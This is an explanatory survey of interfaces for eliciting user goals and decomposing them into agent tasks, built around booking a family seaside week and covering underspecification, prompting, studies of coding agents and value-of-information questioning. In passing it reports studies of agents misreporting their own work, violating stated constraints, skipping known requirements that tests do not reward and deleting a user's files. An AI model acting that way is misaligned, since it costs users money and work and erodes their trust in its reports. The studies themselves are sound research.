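# Interfaces for eliciting user goals and decomposing them into tasks for AI agents

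## From a wish to an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that uses tools to act over many steps instead of only replying. A tool is any program the model can call, for example to open a web page, search a calendar or submit a payment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, warns that some tool calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An agent that misunderstands a request may spend the user's money before anyone notices the mistake, whereas a chatbot would only produce a useless answer.

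People usually start an agent with a prompt, a free-text instruction that the system acts on as given. They generally care about an end state, a description of what should be true when the work is over, without the steps that lead there. Task decomposition breaks that end state into subtasks, with the order and dependencies between them. Elicitation is any process that draws out what the person wants, whether through questions, examples to choose from or observation. The interfaces described here do both, and the better ones also let the person catch what the agent misread.

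Two further terms come from economics and decision theory. A preference is a comparison between outcomes. Someone who prefers a quiet village to a resort would choose the village if both were available. Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for the person. A program can use these numbers to compare many outcomes at once and to weigh, for example, an hour less on the road against a better beach.

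### A week by the sea

The request "Book a week by the sea for the four of us in July, under 3,000 euros" specifies the length of the stay, the number of people, the month and a price limit. It leaves open whether the place should be quiet or lively, how long the four are willing to travel, who shares a room with whom, and which bookings they must be able to cancel. It also leaves open whether the 3,000 euros cover meals and the journey, and whether "book" means the agent should pay at once or come back with a proposal.

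This request is underspecified because several outcomes would satisfy it as worded, but the person would not accept them all equally. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) explains that underspecification overlaps with ambiguity but is distinct from it. An ambiguous expression has more than one meaning in the language. A request is underspecified when the available information is not enough to settle on one interpretation, even if the words are clear. "By the sea" is ambiguous, since it could mean a sea view or a twenty-minute drive. The request does not mention sharing rooms, so on that point it is underspecified but not ambiguous.

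Carelessness is not the only reason people write this way. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a prompt might have to grow to the scale of the pixels to specify every detail of an image in words. Good prompts state what is essential and leave the rest implicit, so problems arise when someone leaves out something essential. What is essential depends on the purpose. If a picture of a family at breakfast is meant to advertise furniture, the table probably matters more than the food.

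The same researchers turn this into a simple measure of utility. They split what the person wants into details, give each detail *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for its importance, and check whether the outcome *y* satisfies it (χᵢ = 1) or not (χᵢ = 0):

U(y) = Σ wᵢ χᵢ(y) / Σ wᵢ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that quiet has a weight of 1, a journey under five hours 0.6, and a separate bedroom for one of the four 0.4. A lively resort close by with the right rooms scores 1.0 out of 2.0, or 0.5. A quiet village nine hours away, also with the right rooms, is the better choice at 0.7. An agent that hasn't been told about the preference for quiet scores only the other two details. It gives the resort a perfect 1 and the village 0.4, so it books the resort. One question about noise would have raised the result from 0.5 to 0.7, and this gain is roughly what decision theorists mean by the value of a question.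 The example shows how a single omission can reverse a choice that looks indisputable to the agent, although the formula is crude. It assumes that details add up, whereas a long journey may matter less to people who can sleep on the train.

The effect of an omission also depends on what is left out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and blurred or removed, one at a time, the goal, the context (which files or sources to use) and the constraints (what the agent must not do). They then ran 20 combinations of model and agent software on every version. Compared with full information, an unclear goal lowered the share of runs that finished the task by 57.2 percentage points, in part because some agents stopped to ask and the test supplied no answers. Unclear context mostly made the work more expensive. Unclear constraints lowered the share of runs that finished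 by only 2.1 points, but the share that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. A wish to be able to cancel is such a constraint. An agent unaware of it would still book the holiday and send the confirmation numbers, and the user would not see from them that the money is lost if a child falls ill.

### Three kinds of gap

Some of what the request leaves out is fact that the person knows but did not mention, such as that one of the four gets carsick or that school ends on the tenth of July. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a set of test tasks for travel assistants, has a similar category called "implicit preferences", which the user knows but the assistant can learn only by drawing them out. A direct question will often bring out this information. Sometimes the person has already hinted at it. In *UserBench* (2025), another set of travel tasks, a simulated traveller who wants direct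 flights mentions only "I always keep my schedule packed tight" and a liking for routes with little time in transit.

Other gaps are preferences that a person would recognise only on seeing options. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents. One traveller had a sense of the hotels she liked but found it too abstract for keywords or filters: "I don't know how to tell the system what I want." She preferred to browse. Another, looking for restaurants suitable for her child, ruled one out as soon as she read a review complaining about the noise. Before that, she had not counted quiet as part of "suitable for a child", or at least could not have typed it as a requirement.

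Some preferences have not yet formed. One of Sun's travellers was browsing suggestions for a trip to Japan when she saw a picture of red maple leaves, and from then on she looked for places where the autumn colour would last until her dates. No question asked the day before could have revealed that preference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, therefore treat discovering an intent as a different problem from eliciting one that already exists. The line between these preferences and the previous kind is blurry, though. In their model, people are already disposed towards what they discover, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some people may instead construct a wish from whatever the assistant happens to show them.

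"The four of us" makes all of this worse, because the person who types the request speaks for three others and may not know their wishes well. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests agents on trips for several people, gives each traveller a separate table of preferences, with places they insist on or refuse, and personal limits on budget and on how strenuous the days may be. The request for a seaside week therefore leaves out details about four people, only one of whom is in the conversation.

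### The path from wish to result

Between the request and the week at the sea lie six steps.

| Step | In the holiday example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit | The agent asks about travel time and shows photographs of a few towns. | It asks about things that hardly matter, or skips the asking and starts to book. |
| Represent the goal | It records what it has learned: four people, July, at most 3,000 euros, quiet if possible. | A loose wish hardens into a rule, or a firm limit ends up as a loose wish. |
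| Decompose | It splits the job into choosing the week, finding a house, arranging the journey and paying. | A subtask is missing or comes too early, so that the agent buys train tickets before it knows whether the house is free. |
| Execute | It searches, fills in forms and pays. | It understands the job and still enters the wrong date. |
| Check | It compares the bookings with a completion condition, the test that decides whether the end state has been reached. | The test covers price and dates only, and a house above a nightclub passes. |
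| Correct | The person looks at the result and asks for changes. | The person notices too late, or the agent repairs the one complaint and leaves its cause in place. |

Several of these failures turned up when Sun and colleagues had their travellers try two AI planning tools, Google's Gemini and the one on Tripadvisor. The tools tended to produce an itinerary before gathering much information. A man who had mentioned a general interest in museums got four museum visits in three days. For a traveller attending a conference, Gemini scheduled leisure activities during the sessions. These trials date from the summer of 2024, and the technology changes quickly, so newer tools may well avoid the more obvious mistakes.

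More recent evidence comes from programming, where agents are heavily used and the logs survive. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 episodes across 20,574 real sessions in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. An episode can fall into more than one category. In 26.95% of episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. For instance, a developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and the agent built an endlessly scrolling page. The agent wrote faulty code in 17.82% of episodes and misreported the state of its own work in 22.58%, which undermines the checking step. In the largest category, 38.33%, the agent violated constraints the developer had explicitly stated. Better elicitation would do little to prevent these violations, since the agent already had the information.

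The log shows that the problem was resolved in only 9.33% of episodes, and 91.49% of those resolutions took an explicit correction by the developer. The study's counts leave out misreadings that nobody noticed or that developers silently fixed by hand, so they are a poor measure of how often agents misread people overall.

The steps do not run strictly in order, either. The traveller who saw the maple leaves was already choosing among options when her goal changed, and a system that treats the first step as finished by then will plan her trip to Japan around the old goal.

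### A ladder of interfaces

How many of these steps fall to the person depends on the tool. One online essayist has arranged tool interfaces in six levels, each of which takes something more off the person's hands:

1. With a hammer or a machine workshop, people work out what they want and how the tool can achieve it, and then perform every action themselves.
2. With a washing machine, a 3D printer or a conventional programming language, they still work out the goal and the method, but then translate them into the tool's own terms and let it act.
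3. With AI as the essayist found it, they work out the goal and the method and explain them in whatever format comes naturally.
4. At the next level they work out only the goal and state it in a natural format. The tool finds the method.
5. Further up, they work out the goal and need not state it at all.
6. At the top, the tool works out what they want.

The holiday request belongs on the fourth level because it names an end state rather than a single step. The essayist thought the fifth level would need something close to mind reading and was a long way off, and that the sixth would follow soon after. A "natural format" for expressing a wish can be a sketch, a table or a reference to somebody else's work, as well as prose.

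Each level is more useful than the one below it, other things being equal, but the essayist worries that they never are, because feedback may get lost at higher levels. Someone using a hammer sees the nail bend and adjusts the next blow, while someone who delegates planning a holiday may not discover a misunderstanding until they reach the hotel reception. One of Sun's travellers had a milder version of this problem. Gemini's summary of a city saved the traveller from searching but left out a well-known attraction that an ordinary web search showed immediately: "I would have never known that there is a famous zoo." Hours of browsing are tedious, but they also help people discover what they want. The fourth level relies on the person having already worked out the goal, which is a sound assumption for unstated facts but not for preferences that people would discover only by seeing the options.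 The essayist suggests that a capable tool could avoid this loss of feedback by building a specialised interface for the task, with quick and tangible feedback.

### Why this is an alignment question

Alignment, in AI research, means getting a system to pursue what the people behind it intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists, as one source of misalignment, a developer or user giving a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the one they had in mind. OpenAI also puts misunderstanding the task under "misaligned goals", as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It puts execution errors, where the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out, in a separate category.

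The separation matters because an agent can follow instructions competently and still pursue the wrong reading of a request. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again," and the agent writes a working one. But the shop's request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, with only the response lost, so the new module charges customers twice.

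Models that can complete a fully stated task often fail to work out what a user wants from a vague request. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in 14 models. On shopping tasks, all of them scored between 81% and 88% when the task was fully stated. A simulated customer then opened with a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy" for a toy excavator, and the models could ask questions before choosing. On average, they identified the right product among 15 candidates 22% of the time. The figures were 28% for office work and 32% for programming, and people who took the same test reached 48%. Many models chose an answer after very few exchanges. Their high scores on fully stated shopping tasks make it hard to attribute the gap to a lack of shopping skill. However, the researchers ran the models with reasoning off or at its lowest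 setting, so the results may understate what current models can do with more reasoning.

Liu and colleagues report a similar drop on software and research tasks. The success rates of eight frontier models fell by 53 to 67 percentage points when the instruction contained only what a partly informed user would have known. These opening instructions were deliberately incomplete, covering at most two of the five requirements. Real instructions are often incomplete too. Of 100 that developers had given to coding agents, 56 omitted something that later proved necessary. The project itself contained enough information to infer about half of the useful requirements that developers added afterwards. Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat an instruction as evidence of what the person needs. This is sound advice for the shop, where the agent can find the answer in the logs. It is less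 useful for the holiday, because no hotel database records whether these four people want quiet, and the agent has to get the answer from them.

An agent can also go wrong by inferring too much from a request. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask for an interpretation "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who wants "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten. For the week by the sea, booking four beds in one windowless room at 2,999 euros would be too literal. An agent that booked the mountains because it had decided the family needed a rest from crowds would be too liberal, since that decision belonged to the family.

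## What a prompt carries and what it leaves out

The family usually tells the agent what they want by typing into an empty text box. A booking website, by contrast, has a search form that requires dates and a number of guests, so it catches some omissions. Its filters for free cancellation or distance to the beach also remind people of wishes they had not thought to state. People using such websites divide the job themselves, looking for a house on one site and trains on another, and they notice a wrong month as soon as the results appear. With a prompt, they have to notice what is missing unless the agent asks. The agent then decides how to divide the work, and a misreading can stay hidden until the bookings arrive.

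### The gulfs between a person and a system

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes these difficulties as two gulfs. The gulf of execution is the distance from a person's goals to the commands a system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from the system's state to the person's judgement of whether the goal has been reached. Designers narrow the first by matching commands to the way people think about their task, and the second by making displays easy to read and judge.

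Hutchins and colleagues also contrasted two kinds of interface. In a conversation, the user and the system exchange words about a world that isn't shown. In a "model world", the objects are on the screen and the user acts on them directly. Their example is a scatter plot with a straight line that fits it badly. The user can easily see that the points form two clusters, so they circle each cluster and analyse it separately. Nobody looking at the table of numbers would have known to ask for that. Language has its own strengths, especially abstraction, but a prompt is conversational, and an agent does much of its work where the user isn't looking.

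Language models have greatly narrowed the gulf of execution, since people no longer need to find the right command. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) argue that this exposes an earlier step that designers had mostly taken for granted, in which people turn a goal into an intention specific enough to act on. Someone who clicks "Bold" has evidently decided what they want, but someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor" may not have decided how long it should be, whether it should be funny, or whether to mention that Taylor is retiring. Subramonyam and colleagues call the remaining distance the gulf of envisioning. People don't know what the model can do, how best to instruct it, or what to expect back. They can correct the output, but they tend to fixate on the first example they see, and a series of small corrections may produce a mediocre result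 when a different starting point would have led to a better one.

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, rework the two gulfs for systems to which people describe an outcome instead of choosing an operation. They divide the problem into three:

- Specification alignment is agreement on what to produce. Asked to "Write a TODO app", a coding assistant might first describe what it has understood: an app in JavaScript in which users can add and delete items.
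- Process alignment is agreement on how to produce it. The assistant might say which software libraries it will use, and the user might object to one.
- Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand the result, for instance by running the app in a safe test environment.

A user can write instructions about all three into a prompt, but an empty box does nothing to suggest it.

The user and the system also don't need to agree on what a request means before the system acts. Terry and colleagues point out that it is often quicker to let the system guess and then correct it, as programmers do when they ignore an unwanted code suggestion. But when an action is costly, affects safety or cannot be undone, the user should be able to check the system's interpretation first. An agent can safely search for seaside houses on a guess about noise, because a bad list wastes only a minute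 of the family's time, but it shouldn't pay a deposit on the same guess. A plain prompt doesn't include this distinction unless the user thinks to add it.

### The case against prompting

Meredith Ringel Morris, who worked on this three-part scheme with Terry, wants to phase out prompting as quickly as possible. In *Prompting Considered Harmful* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Morris argues that prompts were in effect a tool engineers used to test and debug models, which ordinary people then inherited. Prompts resemble natural language but do not work like it. People in conversation pick up on tone and context, guess what the other person wants and ask when unsure. A prompt gives the model far less to go on, and small changes in spelling or punctuation that would not affect a human listener can change the output. Morris would rather see systems that ask users about their preferences, let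 them sketch when they want an image, or offer menus and templates that let them recognise an option instead of recalling it.

Morris expected that within a few years people would look back on prompting as "a fad of the early 2020s". That has not happened as of late 2026, and people now use prompts to start much longer pieces of work than they did then. Part of the argument is also dated, since one of its examples is an image prompt full of colons and version codes, and current models cope well with rambling, ordinary speech. But the objection about recall applies however well a model interprets a prompt, because the holiday request still leaves out who shares a room with whom.

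The best evidence of what this is like for ordinary users comes from *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026). In the study, 31 people thought aloud while using two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each attempted two tasks of about twenty minutes, drawn from planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk and deciding how to spend 2,000 dollars on personal development.

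They generally managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and many were impressed. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, people planning holidays gave Operator an average of 88.8 and Manus 78.0. For slides, Manus averaged 90.6 and Operator 69.8. Each average comes from 10 to 13 people.

Participants didn't know how much to say in their first prompt, and many felt they had to get it exactly right because the agent would act on it at once. Shome and colleagues call this "prompt gambling". Some people tried to break the job down themselves and sent only the first step, which the agent treated as the entire task. Others included as much detail as they could to keep the agent from doing the wrong thing. Neither group could tell from the screen what the agent needed.

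A participant said of the agent, "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". One complained that the agent had settled on a booking without asking about the room: "Do I want one bed or 2?" Another asked for slides about bats and got mostly pictures with hardly any text, which would suit someone who already knew the subject. Several wanted to choose their own flights. Their preferences about stops, departure times and frequent-flyer miles depended on one another in ways they found hard to write down, although they could presumably have picked a flight from a list in seconds.

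Participants noticed errors late, if at all. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without a message, and some people blamed their own computer or did not realise that anything had failed. Manus, by contrast, produced logs so dense that important steps were hard to find. When the first result was poor, several participants thought it would be faster to start again than to have the agent fix it.

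The study had no comparison group using a chatbot or doing the tasks by hand, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from using agents. It covers only two products, one of which OpenAI has since merged into ChatGPT, and its first-time users may improve with practice. Better models would also fix some of the freezing, but they would be less help to the user who has three flight preferences and no good way to express them.

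### The case for prompting

A text box can accept a request that no designer foresaw. A booking site has no filter for "somewhere my father can walk to the water without stairs", but anyone can type it. Prompting is also quick to start and, where mistakes do little harm, quick to correct.

Programmers rely heavily on follow-up messages. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers had sent to coding assistants in their editing software. Only 5.86% of messages asked for something new, while 24.84% adjusted existing or unfinished code and 7.21% redirected an assistant whose output worked but missed what the developer wanted. A follow-up can be as short as "Nope, still gray." The developers specified the work gradually, partly because they had seen a result and partly because their goals had changed. This suggests that an incomplete first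 prompt is often a sensible way to begin.

However, the researchers deliberately excluded command-line agents, which people give larger tasks and which work alone for longer. Turn-by-turn correction is less useful there, since the agent may take dozens of steps between messages. It's even less useful when a step can't be undone, as when the agent books a non-refundable house.

The other way to defend prompting is to write much longer prompts. *Being a Long Prompter* (2026), a blog post from UW PLSE, a programming-languages group at the University of Washington, observes that if the software an agent produces gets longer while the prompt stays the same length, the agent must be supplying the extra details. The user does not care about some of these details, but does care about others and was too lazy to write them down or had not yet realised they mattered. For example, someone who asks for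 an app that tracks satellites and then complains that it looks plain has discovered a requirement that was never in the prompt.

The post divides a long prompt into core requirements, background and implementation details. Background covers requirements the user has not thought of. An agent that knows why the work matters is more likely to settle an open question the way the user would. "My mother is recovering from a hip operation" is more useful to an agent planning a holiday than "ground floor, please", because it also affects decisions about the beach path, the train changes and the bathtub. The author dictates prompts instead of typing them, on the grounds that people cut details when each word takes effort.

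The post includes one of these dictated prompts, written to make a program that finds subtitles in videos handle text that appears one letter at a time. In it, the author explains the problem and works through how the program's first and last steps would have to change. The author doesn't remember the steps in between, so asks the agent to work those out in the same way, then write a guide but no code yet. These guides are usually more than 500 lines long, and the author revises them before letting an agent build anything.

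This weakens the post's case for prompting alone. Much of the method's safety comes from the author reading and correcting the guide, which is a form of plan review. The author also maintains the program and knows where the difficulties are. Someone planning a trip to an unfamiliar coast could talk for ten minutes without mentioning the tides, because they don't know that the water covers the beach twice a day.

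### What models do with the gaps

Short prompts would matter less if models filled the gaps correctly. In conversation, people rely on their listeners to do this. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding tests, cites the "maxim of quantity", the convention that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People who write programming tasks therefore leave out what they expect any reader to infer, much as hotel guests don't ask for a room with a door that locks.

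In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models infer unstated requirements. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Then they wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements and checked three models' answers against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. Models were good at guessing format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), but poor at guessing requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9%). Holiday plans involve many conditional requirements. For example, a steep path matters if someone has a pushchair, and free cancellation matters more if a child is often ill.

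The guesses were also unstable. How well models met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when it was unstated as when it was stated. A routine update made OpenAI's GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce skimmable answers when the prompt didn't ask for them. A user who relies on an assistant to mention visa rules without being asked may find that it no longer does so after an update.

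Stating every requirement caused a different problem. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but when a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met each one only 85.0% of the time on average. If the misses were independent, an answer would meet all 19 requirements about 78% of the time at the first rate (0.987¹⁹) and about 5% of the time at the second (0.85¹⁹). The misses are probably not independent, so the 5% figure is too low, but a model is clearly more likely to miss something when the list is long. Yang and colleagues got better results from a program that searched for the requirements worth stating and dropped the others.

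These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones follow long instructions better, as the Washington author's experience with 500-line guides suggests. But recent agents still ignore things that users have written down. Tang and colleagues studied logs of developers' objections up to April 2026. They found that objections became rarer over time, but a growing share concerned explicit constraints that the agent had violated.

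Other experiments give conflicting results on how much detail helps. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that well-specified prompts beat underspecified versions by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points in mathematics, medical questions and programming. Simulated prompt writers who had guidelines on what to include for each kind of task came close to the results of full specifications on the questions that the model attempted. Such guidelines do some of what the booking form did, because they show people what they have left out. By contrast, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) presents cases where removing an important constraint from the prompt turned wrong code into correct code. That work is exploratory and compares prompts by hand, so it shows that detail can do harm but not how often. The wording and arrangement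 of a prompt seem to matter as well as its completeness.

*TestJack* notes that agents may recognise an unstated requirement and skip it anyway, since developers often train them on tests that give no credit for it, or instruct them to change as little as possible. Agents also do not reliably become more careful when a wrong guess is dangerous. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 families of software maintenance tasks, based on real incidents involving running systems. The instructions varied in how clearly they identified the system to act on and in how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, while signs that the damage could spread had only a weak effect.

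Tang and colleagues attributed 44.10% of the episodes in which an agent misread a developer to instructions that left something important unspecified. Across all types of complaint, the share was 15.36%. Both figures are rough because the logs did not show a cause in more than a quarter of all episodes. They suggest that fuller prompts would prevent a substantial minority of misreadings and a much smaller share of problems overall.

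### Who decides what in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has the largest set of figures on how people divide work with an agent. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions per prompt.

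The more a user seemed to know about the subject, the more often the session succeeded. Sessions that Anthropic rated as novice reached "verified success" 15% of the time, against 28 to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. Knowledge of the task mattered much more than a coding background. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of their sessions, and everyone else in about 26%. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a script must enforce and spot the case it gets wrong. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for the others.

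A language model, not a human judge, read each transcript, listed the decisions that seemed meaningful and assigned each to the user or to Claude. The decisions were counted without weighting, so a choice of file name may count as much as a choice of database. The list may also omit choices that the agent made without stating them because the request left them open, since these may not appear in the transcript. The 70% figure therefore means that users made most of the planning decisions the model could detect, but it doesn't measure whether they would have been happy with the rest.

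The measures of expertise and verified success overlap. For a verified success, the model had to judge that the person achieved what they set out to do and also find hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit confirmation. The expertise rating came from the same transcript, and one of its three signals was what the user asked Claude to verify. A person who asks for tests will therefore look more expert and also leave the evidence that verified success requires. Some of the gap between 15% and 28 to 33% may come from this overlap. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind, value, subject and month, which rules out some other explanations but not this one. However, the gap is similar in percentage points for at least partial success, which does not require hard evidence (77% against 91 to 92%), so the overlap is unlikely to explain everything. The company could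 not observe whether anybody went on to use the code.

Despite these doubts, the pattern fits the Washington author's success with long prompts and the difficulties of Shome's participants. Knowing a subject helps people see what a request has to contain. In programming, it also helps that the decisions left to execution are often ones few users care about, such as which file the agent edits. On a holiday, the choices of house and train also count as execution, but they are most of what the family will remember. The four of them know a great deal about who gets carsick and who snores, but may know nothing about the coast they are going to, so their prompt is likely to be weakest where the agent has the most to choose.

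## Choosing the question worth asking

An agent planning the family's week by the sea could ask about noise, stairs, bunk beds, water temperature and many other things, but the family will answer only a few questions before losing patience. The agent can choose which to ask using the value of information, a measure from decision theory of how much it can expect a question's answer to improve the decision. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the measure to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

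### What an answer is worth

The calculation needs three things. Let θ stand for something the family may want, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives to it, and U(θ, a) for the utility of action a if θ is in fact what they want. An agent that acts without asking can expect

V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

For each action, it multiplies the utility under each θ by the probability of that θ, adds up the results, and then takes the action with the highest total. The value of a question q is

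VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b′) − V(b)

This sum runs over the possible answers y. The agent gives each answer a probability p(y), works out the belief b′ it would hold after hearing that answer, and finds the value of the best action under b′. The last term subtracts the value the agent could have expected without asking.

Suppose the agent sees a 60% chance that the family wants quiet and has found two places to stay, with these invented utilities:

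| | They want quiet (60%) | They don't (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottage | 10 | 2 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 |
| Resort | 3 | 9 | 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4 |

Without asking, the agent books the cottage, which has an expected value of 6.8. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it books the cottage for a family that wants quiet and the resort for one that doesn't, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. The question is worth the difference, 2.8.

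A quicker calculation gives the same number. The agent was going to book the cottage, so the answer "quiet" changes nothing. The answer "lively" moves the family from a cottage worth 2 to a resort worth 9, a gain of 7. That answer has a probability of 40%, so the question is worth 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. If the agent had already been 95% sure of "quiet", the question would have been worth only 0.05 × 7 = 0.35.

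The answer may also be wrong, since one person is speaking for four. If that person reports the family's wish correctly only 80% of the time, the value drops to 1.4, even though the agent allows for the mistakes.

Now suppose the cottage has a garden, and there is an even chance that the family would enjoy it enough to add 1 to the cottage's utility. The agent is less certain about the garden than about the noise. But the cottage beats the resort even if the family doesn't care for gardens, so no answer would change the agent's choice, and the expected utility is 7.3 whether or not it asks. The question therefore has no value, even though the garden might make the family's week better.

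### Questions that only pay off together

*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska et al., 2000) turned the formula into a procedure. The program asks the question with the highest value, updates its beliefs, and repeats until the expected loss from acting falls below a set threshold. The method is greedy because it values each question as if it were the last.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which this fails, which can be recast as choosing a holiday. An island has six villages around its coast. The family would love two neighbouring villages (a utility of about 0.95 out of 1) and dislike the other four (about 0.05), but the agent has no idea which two they would love. Six agencies each cover a different pair of neighbouring villages and toss a coin to decide which one the guests stay in. The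 family could also stay at a hotel on the mainland, with a utility of about 0.75.

The agent could ask whether they would love one particular village. If they say yes, two pairs remain, and the best agency has an expected utility of 0.725. If they say no, four pairs remain, and the best agency has 0.5. The hotel has a higher expected utility in both cases, so the question has no value by itself. The same is true of the other five villages, so the greedy program asks nothing and books the hotel. Yet two or three such questions would identify the right pair and raise the result to about 0.95, and Boutilier deducted only 0.02 for each question.

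The remedy is to plan the whole series. Boutilier treats the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model for choosing actions one after another when the true state of affairs is hidden. The hidden state here is the person's utility function, which stays fixed throughout. (Whether people have one to begin with is a separate matter.) The agent can either ask a question, which costs something and brings a possibly mistaken answer, or make the decision, which ends the process. The value of a belief is then

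W(b) = max { V(b), max_q [ γ Σ p(y) W(b′) − c(q) ] }

where c(q) is the cost of the question and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes a delayed result count for a little less. The important change is that W appears on both sides. After hearing an answer, the agent may go on to ask another question, and the value of the first question includes whatever that second one would add.

Solving this equation is hard even without any language. A utility function is a list of numbers that can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible hidden states and still more possible beliefs about them. Boutilier used only one narrow type of question, which asked whether someone would prefer a guaranteed outcome to a lottery between the best and the worst one. The program could still only approximate the solution. With four outcomes and six possible decisions, most of the computation took about 3.3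 hours on a PC of the time. After that, the program could choose each question within hundredths of a second, though it sometimes cycled through questions or asked for information it already had.

Choosing a question is even harder in open language, because nobody can list everything a family might want from a holiday, or everything an agent might say to find out. Even with a short list of 20 questions, each with four possible answers, an agent has to evaluate 512,000 conversations to plan three questions ahead. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) note in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that exact planning is intractable and that existing POMDP solvers cannot be applied to goals and conversations in natural language. Every practical method therefore has to simplify the problem or approximate the solution.

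### Looking one question ahead

One compromise is to keep the formula, let a language model supply the numbers, and look only one question ahead. Dong and colleagues have the model output a probability for each candidate goal and then propose a few questions, which must be yes-or-no or multiple choice so that the possible answers form a short list. For each goal, the model predicts how someone with that goal would reply. Finally, it updates its probabilities separately for each possible answer, as though the user had given it. With three questions of four answers each, the model makes twelve updates before asking the user anything.

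REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, allows open-ended questions and goals. It keeps several written guesses about what the user wants and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. It then drafts several questions and possible actions, simulates the user's replies, and scores each action against each guess. On household tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions for these tasks satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did slightly better than an assistant that always asked, which suggests that some questions make the results worse.

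The users in these tests were language models too, so the results show that the calculation works when people behave roughly as a language model expects. Better simulation would not fix two other weaknesses. Neither system plans a series of questions, so both could book the mainland hotel. Neither assigns any value to a question about something missing from its own list of guesses. If no guess includes carsickness, for example, no simulated family objects to a winding road. Overconfidence has a similar effect. If an agent is 99% sure whether the family wants quiet, but is wrong, it values the noise question at 0.07 and skips it.

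### Information gain

A popular alternative needs no utilities at all. Expected information gain, which *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to a 1956 paper by Lindley, ranks questions by how much they reduce uncertainty:

EIG(q) = H(before) − average H(after the answer)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the agent's beliefs are. It is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. In the holiday example, the agent's belief about noise is split 60/40, so asking about it removes 0.97 bits, while its belief about the garden is split 50/50, so asking about that removes a full bit. An agent that maximises information gain therefore asks about the garden first, although the answer cannot affect the booking.

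Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes. If all the utilities in the table were ten times as large, the noise question would be worth 28 instead of 2.8, but it would still provide 0.97 bits. Entropy works better in guessing games, where the agent scores only for the exact answer. Delegated work is rarely like that, and REVOIR did better than a version that chose its questions by information gain.

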